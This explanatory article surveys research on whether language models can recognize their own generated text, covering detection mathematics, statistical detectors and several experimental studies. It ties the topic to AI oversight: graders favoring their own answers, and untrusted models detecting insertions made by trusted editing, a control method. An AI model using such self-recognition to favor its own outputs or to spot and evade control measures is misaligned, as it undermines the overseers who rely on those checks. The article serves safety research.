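# Language models recognizing their own generated text

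## What does it mean for a language model to recognize its own text?

Self-recognition is a language model's ability to tell text it generated from text written by people or other models. Researchers usually test it by showing a model a passage and asking whether the model wrote it. This ability matters because developers now use models to grade and monitor other models, and a grader that can recognize its own answers may favor them. Some safety methods also insert text from a weaker model into the context of a stronger one that its developers do not trust, and these methods work less well if the stronger model detects the insertion. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan et al., 2026) describes these risks and notes that earlier studies contradict one another. Some report robust recognition, while *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports accuracy near chance when models had to pick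 a text's author from ten candidates. The results conflict partly because the studies do not all use the same definitions of "own" and "recognize".

### How a model writes, and what it reads

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model on the longer sequence (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, 2023). The model's input therefore includes every word it has already written.

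A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and near zero the program almost always picks the top one.

The next-token distribution depends only on the sequence so far. If a person typed exactly the tokens that the model would have generated, the model's next prediction would be the same as if it had written them. So a model has no separate record of having written something. It has to infer authorship from the text and from how the text fits what came before, which is why *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of model self-awareness, calls the task "amnesic authorship attribution".

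Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, which produces a base model. G. and Lindsey (2026) stress in *From Simulation to Enaction* that the model's predictions at this stage never affect what it reads next, because the training text is fixed. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences or rewards for success at tasks. This stage typically trains the model to produce only the assistant's side of the conversation.

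Special markers divide a conversation into turns, so that the post-trained model can tell the user's words from those in the assistant turn, the part marked as its own. The model may not have written everything in the assistant turn, because developers, testers and attackers can insert text there, called a prefill. Researchers call text on-policy if it was sampled from the model now reading it and off-policy if it came from any other source, regardless of where it appears in the conversation.

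A character is any speaker or agent whose words a model generates, such as the default assistant, a pirate it plays on request, or a detective in a story. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the character from the system that produces it. On that view, it is not obvious whether the "self" in a self-recognition test is the character or the system.

### Four senses of "own"

In the narrowest sense, a model's own text is text it generated earlier in the current conversation. In a looser sense, it is any text the same model generated, including in other conversations with other users. People also use the term for text generated by a related model from the same developer, or by any AI.

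A model can judge a passage pasted in from elsewhere only by its style and content. When the passage comes from the same conversation, the model has also processed everything that led up to it, so it could in principle check the passage against what it had been about to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of such a check, in which the model compares its earlier internal activity with the words that followed, and suggests that self-recognition might work this way.

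The comparison text largely determines which sense of self-recognition a test measures. If every alternative comes from a human, a model can pass by noticing that one passage sounds like AI. This does not work when the alternative comes from a sibling model. St. Amand and colleagues list the definition of "self" and the pool of other authors among the design choices their experiments did not explore.

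Even the term "the same model" is somewhat imprecise. In *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of AI-text detection, Schnell (2026) points out that one model's output changes with its version, prompt, system instructions, sampling settings and any further training. If a model writes a text under instructions to be chatty and then judges it under instructions to be terse, the text will partly differ from the model's current style.

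### Telling styles apart, knowing one's own, and liking it

A model may be able to distinguish two authors' texts without being able to identify which author it is. *AwarenessBench* tests the two abilities separately. The model continues a snippet of 128 characters, and the testers pair its continuation with the original human one. In the "groups" task, the model is given one such pair as an example and has to match the texts in a new pair to the same two writers. In the "who" task, it has to identify which of the two writers in the example is itself. A model that distinguished the writers every time but mistook the human for itself would score close to zero on an ordinary test of authorship. A score well below chance is therefore evidence that a model can tell the writers apart, but not that it can recognize its own text.

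Preferring a style is also different from recognizing one's own text. A model that post-training has pushed toward a certain kind of answer may rate that kind of answer highly. When asked which of two texts it wrote, it may then use the quality heuristic, which means picking the better one. If the model's own text is better, the heuristic gives the right answer, and that answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. St. Amand and colleagues therefore use nearly identical prompts to ask two separate questions and compare the replies: which response is the model's original output, and which is of higher quality.

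Recognition is explicit when the model, asked who wrote a text, says that it did, and implicit when its processing or predictions change measurably on its own text, whether or not it says anything. G. and Lindsey find signs of both in post-trained models, produced by different mechanisms, so a result about one does not carry over to the other.

### Why generated text carries a trace of its author

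This matters only because models write differently from one another. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier, a separate program trained on labeled examples, that identifies which model wrote a response with high accuracy. For post-trained models, the first few tokens alone are enough for it to do better than chance. Shuffling the words of a response barely lowers its accuracy, which suggests that much of the signal lies in word choice rather than word order.

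That classifier needs thousands of training samples from each candidate. Another trace is in the model's own probabilities, so detecting it requires no such training. Four quantities are enough to describe this trace.

The surprise of a token, measured in nats, is −ln p(x), the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 0.7 has a surprise of 0.36 nats, and one with probability 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30 nats.

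The entropy of the model's distribution, H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), is the average surprise of a next token drawn from that distribution. It is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one has most of the probability.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token in a text. A perplexity of 2 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a fair choice between two tokens.

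The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)), measures how far a distribution p is from the distribution q that produces the tokens. It is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical.

When a model samples a token from its next-token distribution p at temperature 1, each token x occurs with probability p(x). The average surprise when the model reads that token is therefore Σ p(x) × (−ln p(x)), which is the definition of the entropy H(p). So on-policy text at temperature 1 is, on average, exactly as surprising as the model's distribution p predicts.

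If a different source with distribution q drew the token, the average becomes −Σ q(x) ln p(x), the cross-entropy of q and p. This equals H(q) + KL(q‖p), where H(q) measures how unpredictable the source is and KL(q‖p) is the amount added because the model reading the token predicts with p instead of q.

### A worked example

Take a language with three tokens and two authors. The reader is p.

| Token | Probability under p | Probability under q | Surprise to p (nats) | ln(p/q) |
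|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.36 | +0.56 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.61 | −0.69 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.30 | −0.69 |

The entropy of p is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.80 nats. This is p's average surprisal per token on its own text, equivalent to a perplexity of about 2.2. On text from q, p's average surprisal is about 1.25 nats per token, a perplexity of about 3.5. Of those 1.25 nats, 1.05 are the entropy of q and 0.19 are the divergence (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

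The reader can judge who wrote a text better by using the last column, which gives each token's evidence for p over q, than by using surprise alone. When p is the author, the average is 0.7 × 0.56 − 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.18 nats per token, which is KL(p‖q). One token is very weak evidence. Ten tokens give an average of 1.8 nats, or odds of about six to one. A hundred independent tokens give an average of about 18 nats, or odds of tens of millions to one.

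These are averages, and individual texts vary. Over a hundred tokens, the total has a standard deviation of just under 6 nats, so a typical text by p gives between about 12 and 24 nats. For roughly one in a thousand texts by p, the total favors q.

The figure also depends on p and q being equally likely authors to begin with. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the odds from the text, and Schnell shows how much the prior odds can matter when the evidence is weaker. In a class where one essay in a hundred comes from an AI, a detector that catches 95 percent of AI essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones will be right about only about 16 percent of the essays it flags. Similarly, if nearly everything a model reads comes from others, it should not conclude that it wrote a text because of a small resemblance to its own style.

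### What the example leaves out

The example treats tokens as independent, but in real text each token changes the distribution for the next. The identity between surprise and entropy still holds, because it holds at each step given the preceding tokens, and the log probabilities of the steps add up to the log probability of the whole text. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a stronger result for long texts: the average surprise of a model's own output converges to the average entropy of the distributions it computed at each step. The proof assumes nothing about how tokens depend on one another, only that every token the model can produce has a probability above some small fixed minimum.

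For independent tokens, *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) reports that, at a fixed rate of false alarms, the probability of missing machine text falls like e^(−n × KL), where n is the number of tokens. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, construct tests for dependent tokens. The tests' errors also fall exponentially with length, provided the two sources are distinguishable. Schnell notes that more text never hurts an ideal detector but doesn't always help. For example, if two models both recite the alphabet, text of any length gives no evidence about which one wrote it.

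The assumption that the reader knows q is harder to repair. In practice the rival could be any person or any other model, and no single distribution of human writing can replace q. One alternative, which Radvand and colleagues use in a test for unknown authors, is to check only whether the text's average surprise under p matches p's entropy. This comparison discards information. An author who wrote A 77 percent of the time, C 23 percent of the time and B never would average about 0.80 nats of surprise per token under p, almost exactly the same as p's own text, but a reader who knew both distributions would rule that author out at the first B.

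Temperature also affects how surprising a model's own text is under its original probabilities. If a program samples from p at temperature 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the resulting text has an average surprisal of only 0.49 nats per token under the original p. The model did write this text, but its surprisal is well below what the unadjusted probabilities predict.

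Finally, both p and q depend on the prompt, which a reader often does not have. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem. In its example, GPT-4 was asked for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The answer is predictable given that request, but "capybara" and "astrophysics" rarely appear together otherwise. Without the prompt, the text was less predictable to another language model than the average human text.

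### Detectors that use these probabilities

People built tools on such probabilities well before anyone systematically tested models on their own text. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) colored each word of a text by its rank in a model's predictions. Human authors used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In a test with 35 students, accuracy at telling real passages from generated ones was 54 percent without the coloring and 72 percent with it. The method assumed that the generating program favored likely words, as most did at the time.

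Later detectors were designed to correct for how predictable a passage ought to be. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) used another model to make about a hundred slightly reworded versions of a passage, then checked whether the model suspected of writing it gave the original a higher probability than the rewrites. They scored detectors by the chance of ranking a random machine-written text above a random human-written one, so guessing would score 0.5. On fake news from GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, the best earlier method of this kind scored 0.81 and DetectGPT scored 0.95.

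*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao et al., 2023) replaced the rewrites with a calculation close to the argument above. Its score is the entropy minus the surprise, divided by the standard deviation of the surprise. Each of five open models scored passages written by itself or by a human. Entropy alone was useless, at 0.50 on the same measure, while surprise alone reached 0.87 and the combination reached 0.99. So for these older models, the probabilities contained nearly everything needed to tell the model's own text from human text.

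Bao and colleagues found that human passages scored close to 0 and machine passages around 3. By the identity above, text that a model samples at temperature 1 should average 0 when the same model scores it. The machine passages were therefore more predictable than text sampled this way from the scoring model, perhaps because the sampling settings favored likely tokens or because a different, more confident model wrote them. Human text can also score near 0, because a model trained on human text has learned roughly how uncertain to be about it. Detectors of this kind measure excess predictability, which is a good sign that a machine wrote the text but a weaker sign that one particular model did.

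Binoculars, built by Hans and colleagues, is explicitly a general detector. It divides a text's surprise under one model by the surprise that a closely related model's predictions would cause on the same text, which cancels much of the effect of a missing prompt. It caught over 90 percent of ChatGPT's samples while flagging one human text in ten thousand, and it classified the capybara passage correctly. *SPADE* (November 2026) still compares against Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, using newer models for the scoring. Hidden prompts remain a weakness for these detectors. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that when machine text answers an instruction, its scores can shift until they largely overlap with those of human text.

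Famous texts are the clearest examples of text that a model finds predictable but did not write. Models have seen the US Constitution so often in training that they can nearly recite it, and the detector Binoculars scores it well inside the range for machine-generated text. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, showed memorized texts like this to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open post-trained model from Meta, and asked whether it had written them. The model's uncertainty while reading these passages was very low, but it denied writing them almost every time. It was therefore not following a simple rule that unsurprising text is its own.

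A detector scores text using an external formula that someone chose for the purpose. A model asked "did you write this?" is not given such a score. It computes a probability for each token as it reads, but predicting text does not require it to compare those probabilities with the tokens that actually appear, or to use that comparison when answering a question about authorship. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model uses the trace that its own generation leaves in a text.

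## Can models pick out their own text when asked?

The most direct test is to show a model some text and ask whether it wrote it. Five studies did this between 2024 and 2026. Much of the disagreement between their results comes from how the researchers asked the question and whose text they used as the alternative.

### Summaries and continuations

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that already had human summaries. XSUM has one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and CNN/DailyMail has summaries of three or four short lines. Three post-trained models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, summarized the same articles, and the researchers then asked each model to pick out its own summaries.

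In the pairwise test, the model saw an article with two summaries and answered "1" or "2" to show which one it had written. Models often favor an option because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own summary. GPT-4 was 73.5 percent accurate at telling its own summaries from those written by people and the other two models. Its average probability for its own summary was 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2 stayed within 0.02 of chance on both datasets. The paper says that all three models beat 50 percent, but GPT-3.5 did so only on XSUM, where it averaged 0.54, compared with 0.48 on CNN/DailyMail.

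The order of the two summaries strongly affected the models' answers. GPT-4 picked a different summary when the order was reversed in 31 percent of XSUM pairs and 38 percent of CNN/DailyMail pairs. When it picked the same CNN/DailyMail summary in both orders, it picked its own 96 percent of the time. Llama 2's answers on CNN/DailyMail depended entirely on the order.

How well the models did also depended on who wrote the other summaries. All three were best at telling their own summaries from human ones. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own from GPT-4's.

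Panickssery and colleagues also showed models one summary at a time and asked them to answer yes or no to whether they had written it. Only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, though its average probability of "yes" was below 0.2 for every source, including itself. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 averaged above 0.7 for every source.

GPT-4 could still score well because the researchers compared probabilities rather than counting answers. They divided the model's "yes" probability for its own summary by the sum of its "yes" probabilities for both summaries. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.04 on its own summary and 0.01 on a human one. It would answer "no" to both, but its score would be 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. GPT-4 scored about 0.71 against human summaries in both collections, and 0.53 and 0.60 against GPT-3.5's summaries.

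In 2024, Laine and colleagues included a harder task in a large set of tests of what models know about themselves and their situation. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), who reused part of the material in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, describe the procedure. A model reads the opening of a human text, from sources such as Reddit and the EU AI Act, and writes a plausible continuation. It then has to tell its continuation from the real one. Several larger models could do this, but Llama-2-7b-chat could not. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes the results as mixed across models but clearly above chance for some. Because the other continuation was always written by a human, a model could have passed by recognizing AI text in general rather than its own.

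There were early signs that these results would not generalize. In 2023, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested self-recognition with pairs of ten-sentence fables. Panickssery and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on that task, and that GPT-4 was right less than half the time.

### Security questions

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, based their test on the security questions companies use to verify customers, such as the name of a kindergarten teacher. They had ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B, each write 500 questions whose answers would help it tell another instance of itself from a different model. All ten then answered a sample of the questions without being told what the answers were for. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer, then asked each model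 to pick its own answer out of two, three or five. Each model made more than 45,000 such choices.

Many of the questions called for an arbitrary answer, such as an invented entity with three unique powers. Such questions have no single correct answer, so a model that could use its own probabilities should have an advantage. But the models did no better on questions they had written themselves, and at most five of the ten exceeded 70 percent accuracy on any one question.

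To compare accuracy across choices among two, three and five answers, Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model gives each answer a hidden score and picks the one with the highest score. Scores for other models' answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Scores for its own answer have the same variance and mean X, so X measures how well the model recognizes itself. With two answers, the model is right with probability Φ(X/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If X is 1, the model is right 76 percent of the time with two answers and about 49 percent with five, so these two accuracies indicate the same ability.

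On this common scale, some models scored above 50 percent in every setting, while others scored well below it, which guessing would not produce. The low scores arose because weaker models often claimed stronger models' answers as their own. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 percent of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30 percent of the time. The models' ranking of each other's answers roughly matched public capability rankings, with GPT-4 as the clear exception. When the researchers instead asked models which answer they preferred, the pattern was much the same. They concluded that the models were picking the answer that looked best, regardless of which model wrote it.

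They also paired answers to two different questions and hid the questions. The shared ranking then weakened, and many models moved toward 50 percent. This fits their conclusion, since it is hard to judge an answer's quality without knowing the question.

Quality does not explain all of the results. The models were most accurate on answers that showed a recognizable habit, such as Llama 3 70B complimenting the user or Opus saying it could not help and then helping anyway. On answers limited to 100 words, Opus was right 82 percent of the time when its answer had such a preamble and 62 percent when the answer had neither a preamble nor a refusal. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 80 and 67 percent, and 88 percent on answers that contained a refusal. Refusing and then helping is not an obvious sign of quality, so the models may have been recognizing a habit in these cases.

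Davidson and colleagues conjecture that preference training teaches a model to produce whatever its raters would like best. A model trained this way may treat any highly rated text as something it would have written. If developers all use large pools of human raters with similar tastes, their models would also agree on which answers are best.

### One text at a time, from ten possible authors

*Know Thyself?* tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all 1,000 texts of each length, one at a time. In one task it answered yes or no when asked whether it had written the text, and in the other it chose the author from a list of all ten models.

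The yes/no results are easy to misread because only one text in ten was the model's own. A model that always answered "no" would be right 90 percent of the time without recognizing anything. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging two rates, the share of its own texts that a model accepts and the share of other texts that it rejects. A model that always answers "no" gets 0 percent on the first and 100 percent on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent. The table gives accuracy and balanced accuracy for three made-up models, each reading 1,000 texts, 100 of them its own.

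| Answers | Own texts accepted | Other texts rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 90% | 50% |
| Always "yes" | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 10% | 50% |
| "Yes" to 40% of its own texts and 25% of others | 40 of 100 | 675 of 900 | 71.5% | 57.5% |

The last model can recognize its own text to some extent, but its plain accuracy is far lower than that of the model that always answers "no".

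Most of the real models also fell below 90 percent. Their mean accuracy was 82.1 percent on the short texts and 72.3 percent on the long ones. Every model mostly answered "no" except Gemini on the long texts. The lowest score, 11.4 percent, must be Gemini's, because only a model that says "yes" to almost everything can score that low.

*Know Thyself?* also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's own texts that it accepts with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. No model reached 30 percent. The last model in the table would get about 22 percent, and only 15 percent of its "yes" answers would be right. A "yes" from any of the ten models was therefore nearly worthless as evidence that it had written the text, though the scores don't rule out weak recognition.

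Part of the problem was that GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never said a text was theirs. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 leaned toward "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". GPT-4 had been just as reluctant in the summary experiments, but there the researchers compared its probabilities, which could reveal recognition that a count of yes/no answers would miss.

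When models had to name the author of a text, their overall accuracy was between 10 and 11 percent at both text lengths, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Between 94 and 98 percent of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40 percent of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves, depending on text length. Accuracy changed little in a separate condition where the models were told beforehand that one of the ten had written each text.

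For this task, a model must recognize its own text and also know its own name. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name, since its training data did not include its own release. GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai, identified itself as Claude in half of the trials that asked who it was. In their reasoning traces, models also treated GPT and Claude as top-tier and credited them with well-written text. This resembles the tendency Davidson and colleagues had found, but here it often led models to credit a different model. Researchers have since given newer models the harder task of naming authors without a list, which the next section covers.

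### Running the same models through different tests

By 2026, the studies differed in their models, tasks, comparison authors and scoring, all at once. St. Amand and colleagues (August 2026) kept the models the same and varied the test.

They varied whether a model judged one text or a pair, and where the texts appeared. In the user-turn version, one user message contained the original request, the candidate text and the question about authorship. In the assistant-turn version, the candidate text appeared in the assistant turn as the model's own reply, and the user then said that it might have come from another model. Earlier studies had all used the user turn. The assistant turn is closer to trusted editing, a safety method in which a weaker but trusted model rewrites part of a stronger model's output.

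The texts came from 250 prompts in four domains: summaries of WikiHow articles, open-ended chat, questions on sensitive topics (for example, how to fake a bank statement) and programming problems. Every model answered every prompt at temperature 1.

The tests covered 21 models from seven developers. Three models ran both with and without written reasoning, and counting each mode as a separate evaluator gives 24. All 24 evaluators took the user-turn recognition tests, and 13 completed every version, including those in the assistant turn. Eighteen evaluators that answered without reasoning first were asked about quality.

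When testing single texts, the researchers told the model that half were its own. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which gives the model's own texts and the others equal weight, so an evaluator that accepts or rejects everything gets 0.5. They asked about each single text twice, swapping which digit meant "yes", and showed each pair in both orders.

The test format had a large effect on scores. In the user-turn pairwise test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 without reasoning scored around 0.8 or higher in all four domains, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 0.95 on summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below chance in several domains. When judging single texts, most models scored close to 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to eighth, and Qwen 3.0 80B from third to twelfth. GPT-4.1 did well in both formats, and Opus 4.1 still scored high in every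 domain except code.

The researchers suggest that pairs are easier because the model has about twice as much text to work with and can compare the two candidates. A single text also requires a threshold for how strong a resemblance must be to count as a "yes", and the earlier studies show how badly models can set it. Some information may also be lost before the model answers. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity can separate its own text from others' even when its answers about single texts do not.

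### How much is just choosing the better text?

St. Amand and colleagues tested for the quality heuristic using Elo scores from Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. By the standard Elo formula, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the time. For each pairing, they subtracted the other model's score from the evaluator's and checked whether the difference predicted how well the evaluator recognized its own text.

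Evaluators were more accurate the further their Elo scores exceeded the other author's. They came close to perfect accuracy against much weaker authors and fell below chance against stronger ones. The analysis fits the equation y = α + βx, where y is accuracy, x is the evaluator's Elo score minus the other author's, and β is a slope that all evaluators share. The intercept α, which differs by evaluator and domain, is the accuracy expected when the two models have equal scores. In the user-turn pairwise test, the slope was 0.15 per 100 points and the average intercept was 0.60, so an average evaluator would score about 0.75 against an author 100 points weaker and 0.45 against one 100 points stronger.

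Across the four recognition tests, the Elo gap explained 23 to 34 percent of the variation in an evaluator's accuracy within a domain. The slopes were much shallower for single texts, at 0.05 to 0.06, than for pairs, but about half of that difference comes from the scoring. An evaluator accepts its own text at the same rate whoever the rival is, so the gap can only affect the half of balanced accuracy that measures how often it rejects the rival's text. The gap explained a similar share of the variation for pairs and single texts, which suggests that models rely on quality in both.

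The evaluators' quality ratings also suggest that they tend to claim the text they think is better. In the pairwise tests, the rate at which evaluators claimed their own text tracked the rate at which they rated it higher, with R² between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the domain. (R² is the share of variation in one measure that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for.) For single texts, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. A strong correlation doesn't show which judgment drives the other, because a model that recognized its text and liked it for that reason would produce the same pattern. Self-recognition explains the below-chance scores less well, because a model that claims a stronger rival's answer over its own is not recognizing itself, and quality is the obvious explanation for its choice.

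### What remains at equal Elo

Most evaluators scored above 0.5 against authors with the same Elo score. They should have scored 0.5 if quality were the whole explanation and Elo measured it perfectly.

| Test | Average accuracy at equal Elo | Evaluators above 0.5 | Evaluators whose 95% interval is entirely above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turn, pairwise | 0.599 | 21 of 23 | 17 |
| User turn, single text | 0.540 | 19 of 23 | 19 |
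| Assistant turn, pairwise | 0.598 | 12 of 12 | 9 |
| Assistant turn, single text | 0.516 | 8 of 12 | 8 |

The counts are out of 23 and 12 because one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, has no Arena score.

Moving the texts into the assistant turn did little harm to pairwise recognition and improved it for some models. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 0.72 to 0.79 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.54 to 0.69. With a single text in the assistant turn, all twelve evaluators scored within 0.05 of chance, and Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 0.544. GPT-4.1, which had scored 0.60 on single texts in the user turn, fell to 0.49.

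Models differed widely even at equal Elo. In the user-turn pairwise test, Qwen 3.0 80B scored 0.78 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.75, but both scored only 0.51 on single texts. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored below chance on both tests.

These leftover effects are weaker evidence of recognition than they may appear. Arena scores reflect the average taste of voters across all sorts of requests. An evaluator that likes the kind of answer it tends to write could claim its own text over an equally popular rival's, and so score above 0.5 at equal Elo without recognizing its text. St. Amand and colleagues acknowledge that models with similar scores can still differ in quality on a particular task. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow because they ignore that all the evaluators faced the same rival authors.

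In the full pairwise data, stronger models were better at recognizing their own text, with correlations between capability and self-recognition of 0.58 to 0.80 depending on the domain. When the researchers kept only pairs of models within 20 Elo points of each other, those correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. The apparent link therefore came largely from pairing stronger models with weaker ones. A few models still scored above chance in this subset, including Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro in pairwise tests, but it contains few pairs, and many of them match two models from the same developer.

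### Teaching models to recognize themselves

Self-recognition can also be trained. St. Amand and colleagues trained three smaller models, each on a few dozen to a few hundred examples with the correct answer about authorship, then tested them on formats and domains left out of training. The table shows the average change in accuracy. For the first four rows, the training texts came from open-ended chat, and for the last four, the training used the user-turn pairwise format.

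| Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turn, pairwise | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.56 |
| User turn, single text | +0.13 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Assistant turn, pairwise | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.50 |
| Assistant turn, single text | +0.04 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| Summaries | +0.32 | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Code | 0.00 | −0.11 | +0.33 |
| Sensitive questions | +0.54 | +0.22 | −0.28 |
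| Open-ended chat | +0.15 | +0.30 | +0.18 |

The training transferred across formats for Qwen and across most domains for Llama, but GPT-OSS gained almost nothing in new formats, and Qwen got worse in two of the four domains. The paper concludes that the training transfers broadly, but with three models and small training sets, the safest conclusion is that transfer happens and is hard to predict.

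Some of the largest gains also started from below-chance accuracy. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.56 means Qwen began at 0.44 or lower. It may already have been able to tell the texts apart and only needed to learn which ones to label as its own.

A second experiment supports this reading. The researchers trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own, and trained Qwen to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B, a larger related model. This also worked, and it carried over to some untrained conditions. On sensitive questions, Qwen's accuracy at claiming the GPT-OSS text rose by 95 percentage points, which means it went from almost never choosing that text to almost always choosing it. The training therefore seems to teach a model to claim a particular style, which need not be its own. It can also change which answers a model favors when it acts as a judge.

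### Which disagreements this resolves

The 2026 results largely reconcile the summary experiments with the security questions. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models that Panickssery and colleagues tested, so picking the better summary as its own would have helped it. The same heuristic would have hurt Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 against stronger rivals, and those were the comparisons they struggled with. Davidson and colleagues tested a larger group of models, most of which had several stronger rivals, and the heuristic pushed some of them below chance. However, GPT-4 was no better at telling its own summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, which doesn't fit this explanation, because the bigger gap in quality should have made Llama 2's easier to tell apart.

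The test design helps explain the poor yes/no results in *Know Thyself?*. Judging single texts is hard for nearly every model, and when only one text in ten is the model's own, plain accuracy can hide any weak ability to recognize it. The paper's broader claim that current models consistently fail at self-recognition does not hold for pairwise tests.

St. Amand and colleagues gave their models only two options at a time, so results on naming one author out of ten remain unexplained. They also used no human-written text, so they could not check the strongest early results, which compared models' text with human summaries and continuations. They did not control for correctness or length, although Ackerman and Panickssery had found that Llama 3 8B used length as a cue. The models St. Amand and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier.

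For trusted editing, it may not matter much whether a model recognizes its own text or just judges which text is better. St. Amand and colleagues point out that the difference in quality alone could be enough to identify the weaker model's text.

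## Can the newest models name the model behind a text?

Most of the models in those studies date from 2025 or earlier, and those asked to pick an author from a list of ten did little better than guessing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a harder version of the task, with no list to choose from.

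Each model read a single text and had to name the developer, family and version of the model that wrote it. It had no tools, web access or writing samples for comparison. The prompt required it to list the features that pointed to an author, with a quotation for each, then give its answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.

### Telling AI text from human text

Models have become much better at judging whether an AI wrote a text at all. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models on the same 860 documents. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was right 55 percent of the time, when always giving the same answer would have scored 50. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 94 percent. Most of its errors were on human writing that an AI had rewritten or polished.

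On a larger set of about 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 also detected 97 percent of the AI-written texts. A smaller test by the blogger n8programs, in *AI Has an Eye for AI*, shows the same trend, with results rising from 52 percent for GPT-4 to above 90 percent for GPT and Claude models by early 2026.

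For models this good at spotting AI text, a self-recognition test is informative only if the other texts also come from models.

### Naming the lab

For the main experiment, 34 models from 11 labs each wrote 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 op-eds. After a few refusals, 2,542 texts remained. The median length was about 2,000 words for stories, 900 for articles and 1,000 for op-eds. Five models then acted as detectors. An answer could be right about the lab (Anthropic), the family (Claude Opus) or the exact model (Claude Opus 5.5).

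| Detector | Right lab on Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Right lab on texts from the other eight labs | Right lab on all texts | Right family | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
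| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

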